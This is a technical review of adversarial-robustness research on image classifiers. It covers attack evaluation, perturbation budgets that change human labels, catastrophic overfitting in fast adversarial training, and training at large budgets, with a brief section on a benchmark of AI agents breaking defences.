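In *MAPE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it before classification. On CIFAR-10, MAPE's advantage over an earlier defence, LDT, grew from 3.1% at 4/255 to 105.9% at 24/255, averaged over FGSM and two iterative attacks, UPGD and VNIM. These must be relative gains, because a gap between two accuracies can't exceed 100 points. MAPE's accuracy at 24/255 was therefore a little over twice LDT's, which could mean 60% against 29% or 10% against 5%. Liu and colleagues say that LDT's accuracy fell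 sharply beyond 12/255 and MAPE's only beyond 16/255, so part of the growth in MAPE's advantage reflects LDT's earlier decline.

All three attacks built their perturbations on a different, undefended network. Tests at 8/255 on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, show how much that matters. These are the results under BIM:

| Defence | Perturbations from an undefended network | From the attacker's own copy of the defence | With full access |
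|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 70.3% | 54.4% | 0.1% |
| LDT | 65.1% | 46.8% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | 56.3% | 29.2% | 15.4% |

MAPE is 14 points more accurate than adversarial training when the attacker knows nothing about the defence, and 25 points more accurate when the attacker trains a copy of it. When the attacker has full access to the defence, MAPE is 15 points less accurate than adversarial training, and its accuracy is close to zero.

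Liu and colleagues designed MAPE for attackers who can't see the model, and their results, including its growing lead, support its use against such attackers, at least with the attacks they tried. The lead is not evidence of robust accuracy in the sense of margins, because MAPE's margins are below 8/255 on nearly every Mini-ImageNet image. Its accuracy at 24/255 shows only how rarely perturbations from one other network succeed against it.

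### How much does AutoAttack still miss?

AutoAttack only slightly overestimates the robustness of ordinary adversarially trained networks. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran 17 attacks on ten of the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and counted an image as robust only if every attack on it failed. Nine of the models scored 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack.

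The tenth model, which mixes an accurate classifier with a robust one, had its score fall by 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%, and its rank among the ten fall from third to fifth. As with the ensembles above, the largest error was in a model that combines classifiers, but this error was far smaller.

Xie and colleagues tested a pair of attacks that found slightly more adversarial examples than AutoAttack in about a quarter of the time. The pair lowered scores by a further 0.02 to 0.15 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 to 0.09 points on ImageNet at 4/255. AutoAttack's error is therefore large enough to reorder models a few tenths of a point apart at the reference budgets. The tests covered only those budgets, so they don't show whether AutoAttack misses more at larger ones.

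AutoAttack's error therefore depends mainly on the kind of defence. It was about 0.1 points for most of these networks and 51 points for "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". A defence that makes random choices or combines predictions in unusual ways needs an attack designed for it, and designing one has traditionally taken an expert's time.

### Can AI agents do this work?

AutoAdvExBench measures how well AI agents can break defences without human help. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeds if it cuts a defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images, with perturbations of at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet or 0.3 on MNIST.

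In March 2025, the best agent on the real implementations used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. On the 24 simplified defences, an agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18, while one using Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. Agents did worse on the real implementations largely because the research code was messy. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library.

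AI agents have improved a lot since then, so these figures are now a historical baseline. Running the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so evaluators could attempt a tailored attack on every new leaderboard entry. An agent's failure to break a defence would still prove little about robustness, for the same reason that AutoAttack's failure did.

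## How large can a perturbation be before the correct label changes?

Robust accuracy assumes that an image keeps its correct label under every change within the budget, which is false if the budget is large enough. If an attacker alters a picture of a frog until everyone sees a deer, a model that still answers "frog" is wrong, yet evaluators count the image as robust. Evidence from people and datasets puts the limit far below half the colour range, which is enough to turn every image the same grey.

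### Label-keeping and label-flipping perturbations

Write O(x) for the label that a person would give to image x. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, divide the images within a budget of x into two sets:

$$K_\varepsilon(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon,\ O(x')=O(x)\}$$

$$F_\varepsilon(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon,\ O(x')\ne O(x)\}$$

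Perturbations that lead into K are label-keeping, and those that lead into F are label-flipping. Ideally, a model gives the original label in K and the new label in F. Addepalli and colleagues don't require any particular output for inputs that a person can't assign to a class.

On CIFAR-10, they treat all perturbations at 8/255 as invisible, so the correct label stays the same. At 16/255 the effects are mixed, with one attacked frog looking partly like a deer while other attacked images look unchanged. They see no practical use for robustness at 32/255, because the changes are obvious and often flip the correct label.

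Whether the correct label changes also depends on the kind of attack. At large budgets, gradient attacks on an adversarially trained network tend to produce images that resemble another class, while Square Attack, which tries random changes, mostly leaves the correct label unchanged.

### Models that keep the old label

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's prediction but leaves the correct label the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance-based adversarial examples, which change the label a human would give without changing the model's prediction. In one of the paper's examples, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but some robust models still classify it as a 3.

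To make such images from MNIST digits, their program took digits of other classes, shifted and rotated them slightly, and picked the one closest to the original. It then changed the original to resemble that digit, within the budget. The program altered 100 digits for each norm, and one of the researchers edited another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label:

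| ℓ∞ budget | Digits changed by the program | Digits changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unmodified digits changed label. A version that limited the number of altered pixels succeeded on 55% of digits, altering an average of 26 out of 784.

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the successfully changed digits to several models. At 0.3, an undefended network gave the new human label 33% of the time, while Binary ABS and a PGD model trained at 0.3 never did. At 0.4, the undefended network did so 51% of the time, the PGD model 16% and Binary ABS 8%. These percentages come from only a few dozen images each, but every robust model did worse than the undefended network in every test.

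Among PGD models trained at perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.4, those with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even models trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with them less often than an undefended network did.

Even a correct proof of robustness shows only that a model keeps giving the original label, which doesn't help if the correct label changes. One certified model had a proved accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

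Such a model can still do well on the MNIST test set because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and cleaned up, so crude features predict the label better than they would for handwriting in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, even under perturbations of 0.4. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the models agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method at that time improved robustness to invariance-based examples while preserving robustness to ordinary ones.

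### Distances between classes

Another way to look for the limit is to measure how far apart the classes are. If two images of different classes are a distance d apart, an attacker with a budget of d/2 can move both to the midpoint. A classifier gives the midpoint one label, so it must get at least one of the two images wrong.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data r-separated if images of different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that, for such data, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class has perfect robust accuracy up to r. An image that moves by less than r stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier gives it the same label.

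They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Smallest distance | Half of it | Usual budget, according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. For CIFAR-10, half the distance is about 27/255, more than three times the reference budget.

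Risse and colleagues found larger minimum distances, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for MNIST. They used only 10,000 images from each dataset, and a smaller collection is less likely to contain a very close pair. They also treat the whole distance as the point where a classifier must start losing accuracy. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses half the distance, which is the correct threshold. Halving Risse and colleagues' figures gives about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 but only 9/255 for German traffic signs, so a perturbation size that is safe for one dataset may be too large for another.

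### The lowest error any classifier can have

The smallest distance depends on a single pair of images. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate how many errors an attacker can force across a whole dataset with two classes:

1. Link two images of different classes if they are at most 2ε apart.
2. Choose as many linked pairs as possible without using any image twice.
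3. Count one error per pair, because no classifier can be robust on both images.

If each class has 100 images and there are 30 such pairs, every classifier has a robust error of at least 30 in 200, or 15%. For two classes, some classifier achieves this minimum. Bhagoji and colleagues use ℓ2 for their main results because the classes they tested were too far apart under ℓ∞ for the bound to be informative.

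Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, extend the method to more than two classes, where comparing images in pairs isn't always enough. For three equally likely images from different classes, the lowest possible error is one-half if an attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, and two-thirds if the attacker can make all three identical. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, twice the reference, they report a lowest possible error of zero, while the best certified model had an error of 60%.

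A lower bound of zero doesn't show that perfect robustness is achievable on new images, because the ideal classifier in the calculation already knows every image in the dataset. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, try to account for images outside the dataset. They estimate each class's distribution from the available images, then spread it out by the size of the perturbation. Some errors are unavoidable where the spread-out distributions overlap.

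One estimate is that no classifier can exceed 67.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. But the RobustBench leader scores 73.71% at 8/255, and its robust accuracy can't be lower at 2/255 than at 8/255. Either the estimated distributions overlap too much, or AutoAttack misses many adversarial examples on that network. Too much overlap is the more likely explanation, since much stronger sets of attacks lower the scores of similar networks by only about 0.1 percentage points.

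### What people see in attacked images

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether people could still recognise attacked images. AutoAttack at 8/255 had fooled their network, the current RobustBench leader, on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three team members labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the clean ones, and were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked versions. Their average accuracy on all 10,000 attacked images would be 90.46%, assuming they labelled the other 7,371 correctly.

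The attack caused between six and seven of the 9.5 percentage points by which the raters fell short of 100%, and they would have lost the rest without it. Their overall accuracy of 90.46% means that they were right on about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images, and therefore on about 89% of the clean versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the attacked images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and the rest showed no clear object. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

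So a perturbation of 8/255 can change the correct label of some images, although Addepalli and colleagues assume that it preserves labels. The share of images affected is uncertain because the only three human raters all worked on the project. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not people, so an attack aimed at human perception might change more labels within the same limit.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a less formal test, in which a lecture audience saw CIFAR-100 images perturbed by 8/255 and chose labels from a short list of classes. The audience agreed with the attacker's target class and labelled a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, but the short list made agreement more likely.

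Larger perturbations can change the correct label more easily. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and colleagues in which ℓ∞ perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. They also cite an ImageNet example in which a 16/255 pattern made a cat look like a shower curtain, although random noise of the same size does not have this effect.

People also disagree with one another about some images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), 60 people labelled 1,008 images generated with the help of robust models, with ten answers per image. People agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, while models agreed with people 67.3% of the time. Some of these images may therefore have no single correct label, but that alone doesn't explain why models agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another.

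### Why the estimates disagree

Distances between images in a dataset don't show what the images in between look like. Suppose a photograph of a frog and one of a deer are 54 steps of 1/255 apart, and an attacker gradually changes the frog into the deer. People might start to see a deer after 12 steps, but the dataset wouldn't show this because it contains neither the images in between nor their labels.

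| Classifier | Boundary | Margin on the frog | Margin on the deer | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 27 steps from the frog | 27 | 27 | 100% |
| Agrees with people | 12 steps from the frog | 12 | 42 | 50% |

The distance between the photographs suggests that budgets up to 27/255 are safe. The halfway classifier is robust at any budget below that, but it labels every image between 12 and 27 steps a frog, when people see a deer. It still gets a better score on the usual measure than the classifier whose labels match people's.

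MNIST shows the same discrepancy. Half the smallest distance between images of different digits is 0.37, but Tramèr and colleagues changed the label people gave to about a fifth of digits with perturbations of 0.3. Changing a few strokes may be enough to make a person see another digit, whereas the nearest real example of that digit also differs in thickness, slant and position.

Class distances and lower bounds can prove that a budget is too large for perfect robust accuracy, but not that it is small enough. Tests with people can directly find perturbations that change the correct label, but can't rule out ones that nobody tried. When the methods give different limits, the best guide is therefore the smallest budget with confirmed label changes.

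A better measure of distance would remove the problem, but finding one is as hard as classifying the images. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for any measure that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. With such a measure, copying the label of the nearest known image would classify every image correctly.

### Which changes in ranking count

A change in the ranking of two defences matters only at budgets where most perturbed images keep their correct label. If q% of test images have at least one perturbation within the budget that changes the correct label, those images can account for at most q percentage points of one defence's lead over another. When the lead is g points, at least g − q points must therefore come from the other images, where the usual definition of robustness is sound.

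If the 727 invalid images are the only ones affected at 8/255, q is about 7 points. The nine-point gap between TRADES and PGD-AT on RobustBench is larger, but a lead of two or three points might disappear. At 16/255, N-FGSM leads MultiGrad by 29 points and would stay ahead unless more than 29% of images had label-flipping perturbations.

The reversal between the Mądry model and Binary ABS on MNIST is harder to justify. At a perturbation of 0.4, hand edits changed the label of 88% of digits, so a classifier that always agreed with people could have a robust accuracy of at most 12%. Binary ABS scores about 60%. Even at 0.3, where the limit is 74%, the Mądry model scores 88% and Binary ABS 77%. These limits are rough because they come from only 50 hand-edited digits, but Binary ABS's lead at larger perturbations could come largely from answers that people would consider wrong.

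TRADES and PGD-AT swap ranks a second time on CIFAR-10 as the perturbation grows. This second swap may matter if it happens near 13/255, but it hardly matters if it happens near 38/255, where the correct labels of many images have probably changed.

Visible perturbations matter too because, as Addepalli and colleagues point out, real attackers aren't limited to invisible ones. A visible perturbation still succeeds if a person would read the image correctly but the model doesn't. In tests on models that read marked ballots, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that perturbations were invisible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255. A noticeable smudge could still change a vote if nobody checks the ballot by eye. But darkening an empty bubble until people also see it as filled changes the correct label, so a classifier should read it as filled.

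The relevant limit is therefore whether the label changes, not whether the perturbation is visible. For budgets where both kinds of perturbation exist, Addepalli and colleagues test with attacks that mostly keep the label, such as Square. They compared four CIFAR-10 defences trained at 8/255, including AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training:

| Defence | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Gradient attack at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
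|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 49.9% | 19.7% | 28.5% |
| TRADES | 49.4% | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| PGD-AT | 48.6% | 15.8% | 26.5% |
| FAT | 48.1% | 15.2% | 25.1% |

At 16/255, accuracy is 9 to 11 points higher under Square than under the gradient attack. This is partly because Square misses some perturbations that change the correct label and that the gradient attack finds, and partly because Square is a weaker attack. The four defences rank in the same order in every column.

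## Does training on larger perturbations help against them?

It helps some training methods and harms others. Addepalli and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255 and again at 16/255. They tested both versions with AutoAttack at 8/255 and with a 100-step gradient attack at 16/255:

| Defence | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Attacked at 8/255 | Attacked at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
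| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| PGD-AT | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| PGD-AT | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

Training all four defences at 16/255 instead of 8/255 raises accuracy against attacks at 16/255 by 11 points for PGD-AT and almost eight for FAT, but lowers it by about four for AWP and by nine for TRADES. The two most accurate defences against these attacks change from AWP and TRADES to PGD-AT and FAT. The networks trained at 16/255 rank in the same order under Square Attack, which mostly leaves the correct label unchanged.

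PGD-AT's gain comes with a 16-point loss in clean accuracy. Against attacks at 8/255, it is also two points less accurate than the version trained at 8/255. The larger training budget helps only against larger attacks, raising accuracy from 30.8% to 37.0% at 12/255.

### Why the order reverses

AWP here is TRADES with an extra step that perturbs the network's weights during training. Both penalise changes that an attack causes in the network's output, whereas PGD-AT and FAT train directly on the attacked images.

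A different balance between clean and robust accuracy doesn't explain the reversal. TRADES and FAT have the same clean accuracy when trained at 16/255, but FAT is 13 points more accurate under attack at that budget. Training TRADES at 16/255 instead of 8/255 also lowers its accuracy in every column, both clean and under attack.

The attack used during training may be part of the reason. TRADES uses perturbations chosen to change the output probabilities most, whereas PGD-AT uses ones chosen to raise the classification loss most. Addepalli and colleagues trained a network much like AWP at a fixed 16/255, but with an attack on the classification loss. Both networks had 71.6% clean accuracy, but theirs scored 25.9% at 16/255, compared with 15.9% for AWP. Other details also differed, including the size of the perturbation in the weight step. When Addepalli and colleagues put the TRADES objective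 back into their own full method, accuracy at 16/255 fell by 1.6 points, so the choice of attack probably explains only part of the ten-point gap.

### Conflicting labels and a loss that won't fall

An attack at 16/255 can make a frog look partly like a deer, but adversarial training still labels the image "frog". The network then has to ignore deer-like features that it needs to recognise real deer, which lowers its clean accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that the perturbation size at which this conflict arises depends on the image's contrast. In their examples, perturbations changed the apparent class of low-contrast images at budgets that left high-contrast images recognisable. A training budget that suits high-contrast images can therefore be too large for low-contrast ones.

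Training can also fail before the labels matter. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that above an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.35 on MNIST, the loss on attacked training images hardly fell. The same happened on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. Changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate made little difference.

The loss did fall when Shaeiri and colleagues started from a network already trained against smaller perturbations, so a solution existed that training from random weights had missed. Starting from an ordinarily trained network didn't help. To see why, they plotted the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. At small budgets the loss fell steadily, but at large budgets it had a hump unless the initial weights came from an adversarially trained network. A single line can miss much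 of a loss surface with millions of dimensions, but the plots are consistent with the training results.

However, a falling loss doesn't guarantee robustness. Shaeiri and colleagues could also train MNIST networks at budgets of 0.5 and above, where an attack can turn every digit the same grey, so the attack used in training must have failed to do this.

### The sudden collapse of one-step training

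PGD-AT is slow because it computes many gradients for each batch of images. Fast adversarial training replaces PGD with a single step of size ε, as in FGSM. It works at small budgets, but at larger ones it can fail within a few passes through the data, which is called catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a CIFAR-10 network is trained at 8/255, and around the 13th pass its accuracy against FGSM suddenly jumps while its accuracy against ten-step PGD drops.

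The network has learned to defeat the training attack without becoming robust to perturbations in general. After the collapse, the loss has a sharp peak very close to the clean image, and a full-sized step lands beyond it. Training itself has produced this gradient masking. Larger budgets make the collapse more likely because FGSM assumes the loss is linear over the whole step, and that approximation gets worse as the step gets longer.

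Researchers have tried several ways to prevent it:

- RS-FGSM starts from a random point within the budget, takes the step, and cuts the result back to the budget.
- GradAlign penalises the network when its gradients at nearby points disagree, which triples the cost.
- N-FGSM adds random noise of up to 2ε to each colour value, takes a step of ε from there, and cuts nothing back.

N-FGSM trains on larger perturbations than its nominal budget ε suggests. Uniform noise between −2ε and 2ε has a mean square of 4ε²/3 per colour value, and the FGSM step adds ε², for a total of 7ε²/3. The typical perturbation is therefore about 1.5 times as long in ℓ2 as FGSM's. FGSM still collapses when it takes a longer step without noise, so the extra length alone isn't enough to prevent collapse.

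de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, trained and attacked CIFAR-10 networks at the same budget, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts for the test. Their comparison also includes Free-AT, which reuses gradients from the weight updates, and ZeroGrad, which ignores the smallest gradient values:

| Method | 2/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
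| PGD-AT, ten steps | 79.5% | 58.9% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 32.2% |
| N-FGSM | 79.4% | 56.6% | 48.1% | 41.6% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| GradAlign | 79.2% | 56.3% | 48.1% | 40.8% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| ZeroGrad | 79.4% | 56.1% | 47.1% | 37.6% | 27.4% | 13.1% |
| Free-AT | 74.3% | 53.2% | 46.0% | 39.9% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| RS-FGSM | 78.6% | 54.9% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 79.4% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

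FGSM leads RS-FGSM by 1.5 points at 6/255 but trails it by 46 points at 8/255. RS-FGSM is level with Free-AT at 8/255 but 40 points behind at 10/255. GradAlign and N-FGSM are also level at 8/255, but N-FGSM leads by 1.9 points at 12/255, and the gap is similar under AutoAttack. These rankings compare training recipes, because each entry is a newly trained network. A collapsed network also fails against smaller perturbations. For example, RS-FGSM trained at 12/255 scores zero when attacked at 8/255.

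The budget at which a training recipe collapses depends on the data and the network. FGSM falls to 13.6% at 4/255 on SVHN but still scores 44.0% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, an older network design. RS-FGSM does not collapse at 8/255 in the table above, but it does at the same budget with a wider network. Even two-step PGD training averages only 9.6% at 16/255.

De Jorge and colleagues report that N-FGSM avoids the collapse, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that it also fails at larger perturbation budgets. These findings are compatible, because de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise to keep a wider CIFAR-10 network working at 16/255, and needed other changes on SVHN.

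An evaluator can also miss a collapse by saving the network before it happens. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods, nearly all of them fast, with the same code and network design, and kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images. Plain FGSM training still scored 37.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, probably because this rule picks a version from before any collapse. RS-FGSM averaged 43.1% but varied by about five points between runs.

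Newer fast methods still trade clean accuracy for robustness at large budgets. *SORA* introduces a method that adapts the step size during training. At 16/255, this method has 67.7% clean accuracy, compared with 61.2% for N-FGSM, but is two points less accurate under attack. ATAS, an earlier method with adaptive step sizes, has the highest clean accuracy at every budget, but its accuracy under attack drops from 41.9% at 8/255 to 12.1% at 12/255.

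### Starting small

Extended adversarial training (ExAT) builds on the discovery that the initial weights matter. Shaeiri and colleagues first train a network at an ordinary budget, such as 8/255, and then continue for just five passes at a larger one. Under 200-step PGD on CIFAR-10, they report:

| Training budget | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
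| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

At both 16/255 and 32/255, the most accurate of the three networks is the one that finished its training at that perturbation size. However, the network that finished at 32/255 misclassifies two-thirds of clean images, and its 16% accuracy at 32/255 is only slightly better than guessing among ten classes.

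Results with ExAT also help explain the reversal between AWP and PGD-AT. When Addepalli and colleagues applied ExAT to AWP at 16/255, clean accuracy rose from 71.6% to 75.3% and accuracy at 16/255 rose from 15.9% to 22.6%. For PGD-AT, it raised clean accuracy from 64.9% to 72.0% but lowered accuracy at 16/255 from 26.7% to 23.0%. PGD-AT's lead over AWP at 16/255 therefore shrank from 11 points to less than one. Much of AWP's poor result at 16/255 seems to come from starting training at that budget with random weights.

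A rising schedule serves the same purpose by gradually increasing ε during a single training run. On MNIST, Shaeiri and colleagues raised ε from 0 to 0.4 and reached 91% accuracy at 0.4, compared with 15% for a network trained at 0.3. Much of that 91% may not reflect real robustness, since small hand edits within the same budget can turn most digits into other digits.

### A different budget for each image

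MMA training, the method by Ding and colleagues that uses each image's own margin as its perturbation size, avoids forcing every image to resist the same budget. Its objective is

$$\sum_{\text{correct}}\max\big(0,\;m_{\max}-m(x,y)\big)\;+\;\beta\sum_{\text{wrong}}L\big(f(x),y\big)$$

where the first sum covers images that the network currently labels correctly and the second covers the rest. For each batch, training does the following:

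1. If the network gets the clean image wrong, it learns from the clean image.
2. If it gets the image right, an attack searches for the nearest perturbation that causes a mistake.
3. The network lowers its loss at that point, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image.
4. Once the margin exceeds m_max, the image no longer contributes.

The third step works because the nearest misclassified point lies on the decision boundary. Lowering the loss there moves the boundary past that point, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation to cause a mistake. An image close to another class is perturbed during training by its own small margin instead of by 16/255, which should reduce the conflict between labels. However, someone still has to choose m_max, and if it is large, training keeps pushing the boundary outwards even where the correct label has changed.

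In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set each image's perturbation budget according to how much probability the network assigns to the correct class. They also adjust each image's training target. They trace both catastrophic overfitting and the loss of clean accuracy mainly to images on which the network has little confidence.

### Letting the label change

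Oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT), the method that Addepalli and colleagues propose, tries to treat label-keeping and label-flipping perturbations differently. Write F(x) for the network's class probabilities. The loss is

$$L\big(F(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(F(x+\delta)\,\|\,t\big)$$

where KL measures how far the output on the attacked image is from a target t. On CIFAR-10, training starts at 4/255, stays there for the first quarter of the run and then rises steadily to 16/255. Up to 12/255 the target is simply F(x), as in TRADES. Beyond 12/255 the method alternates between two kinds of batch.

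The first kind allows for a changed label. An attack finds a perturbation δ̂ at 16/255 or more, and the method cuts it back to the current budget to get δ. The target becomes a mixture:

$$t=\alpha F(x)+(1-\alpha)F(x+\hat\delta)$$

Suppose the network predicts 90% "frog" and 5% "deer" for a clean image of a frog, and 20% "frog" and 70% "deer" for the strongly attacked version. With α = 0.8, the target is 76% "frog" and 18% "deer". The network can thus become less certain as the image starts to resemble a deer.

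The second kind of batch looks for perturbations that keep the label. Its attack maximises

$$L\big(F(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)$$

LPIPS estimates how different two images look by comparing a network's internal responses to them. Subtracting it steers the attack towards perturbations that fool the network without making the frog look like something else. The target is again F(x). The method computes LPIPS with an averaged copy of the network being trained, because Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS computed with an undefended network didn't distinguish the two kinds of perturbation.

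Training uses the network's own prediction on the strongly attacked image in place of a human label, so if the network misclassifies that image as a deer, training reinforces the mistake.

### What "best at 16/255" means

OA-AT scores 22.7% at 16/255, four points below PGD-AT trained at that budget, but its clean accuracy is 15 points higher. Addepalli and colleagues also tested versions of OA-AT without the mixed target and the LPIPS term, as well as ATES, which stops the training attack early once the network is wrong by a set amount. This table uses the 100-step gradient attack at both budgets:

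| Training method | Clean | Gradient attack at 8/255 | Gradient attack at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| ATES, 16/255 | 66.8% | 47.9% | 26.5% | 32.6% |
| OA-AT without both terms, fixed 16/255 | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% | 31.8% |
| OA-AT without both terms, rising budget | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
| OA-AT | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |
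| AWP, 8/255 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 19.7% | 28.5% |

From top to bottom, clean accuracy rises and accuracy under the gradient attack at 16/255 falls. PGD-AT is best under that attack, ATES is best under the Square attack, and OA-AT is best among methods with about 80% clean accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues chose the last comparison and tuned the rival methods to reach the same clean accuracy.

OA-AT gains more clean accuracy from its rising budget than from its new terms, the mixed target and LPIPS. The rising budget adds 5.5 points and lowers accuracy at 16/255 by one point, while the new terms together add 3.1 points and lower it by 2.2. Some of that 2.2-point drop could be correct behaviour, if OA-AT answers "deer" when an attacked frog really does look like a deer. But accuracy under Square, whose perturbations mostly keep the label, also falls slightly, from 32.0% to 31.2%, so the new terms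 show no benefit there. They help on clean images and at 8/255.

Which defence classifies more images correctly also depends on how many images are attacked. PGD-AT is 4.0 points more accurate than OA-AT on images perturbed at 16/255 but 15.3 points less accurate on unaltered images, so it gets more images right overall only if the attacker alters more than about 79% of them. If the attacker alters every image but uses smaller perturbations, OA-AT is ahead at 8/255 and PGD-AT is one point ahead at 12/255.

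### How far above the attack to train

Training with a somewhat larger budget than the expected attack sometimes works better than training with an equal one. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at every multiple of 1/255 up to 12/255 and attacked them with 20-step PGD. In units of 1/255, the best training budgets against attacks of size 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 were 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 11. Against an attack at 4/255, the network trained at 8/255 scored 68.5%, compared with 65.5% for the one trained at 4/255 and 65.2% for the one trained at 12/255.

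Training on perturbations slightly larger than the attack's helps, probably because margins tend to be smaller on new images than on training images, and the extra margin makes up for the loss. If the training perturbations are too large, the model loses more clean accuracy than it gains in robustness.

Hou and Liu found that training at the same budget as the attack usually gave the highest accuracy under attack. In their ResNet-18 tests under the same type of attack, at 2/255, accuracy was 79.3% after training at 2/255 and 78.6% after training at 4/255. Sridhar and colleagues found the reverse, with 77.9% after training at 2/255 and 79.1% after training at 4/255. Clean accuracy may explain the difference. It was about 85% for all of Sridhar and colleagues' networks, whereas Hou and Liu's fell from 93% to 84% as the training budget rose from 1/255 to 8/255.

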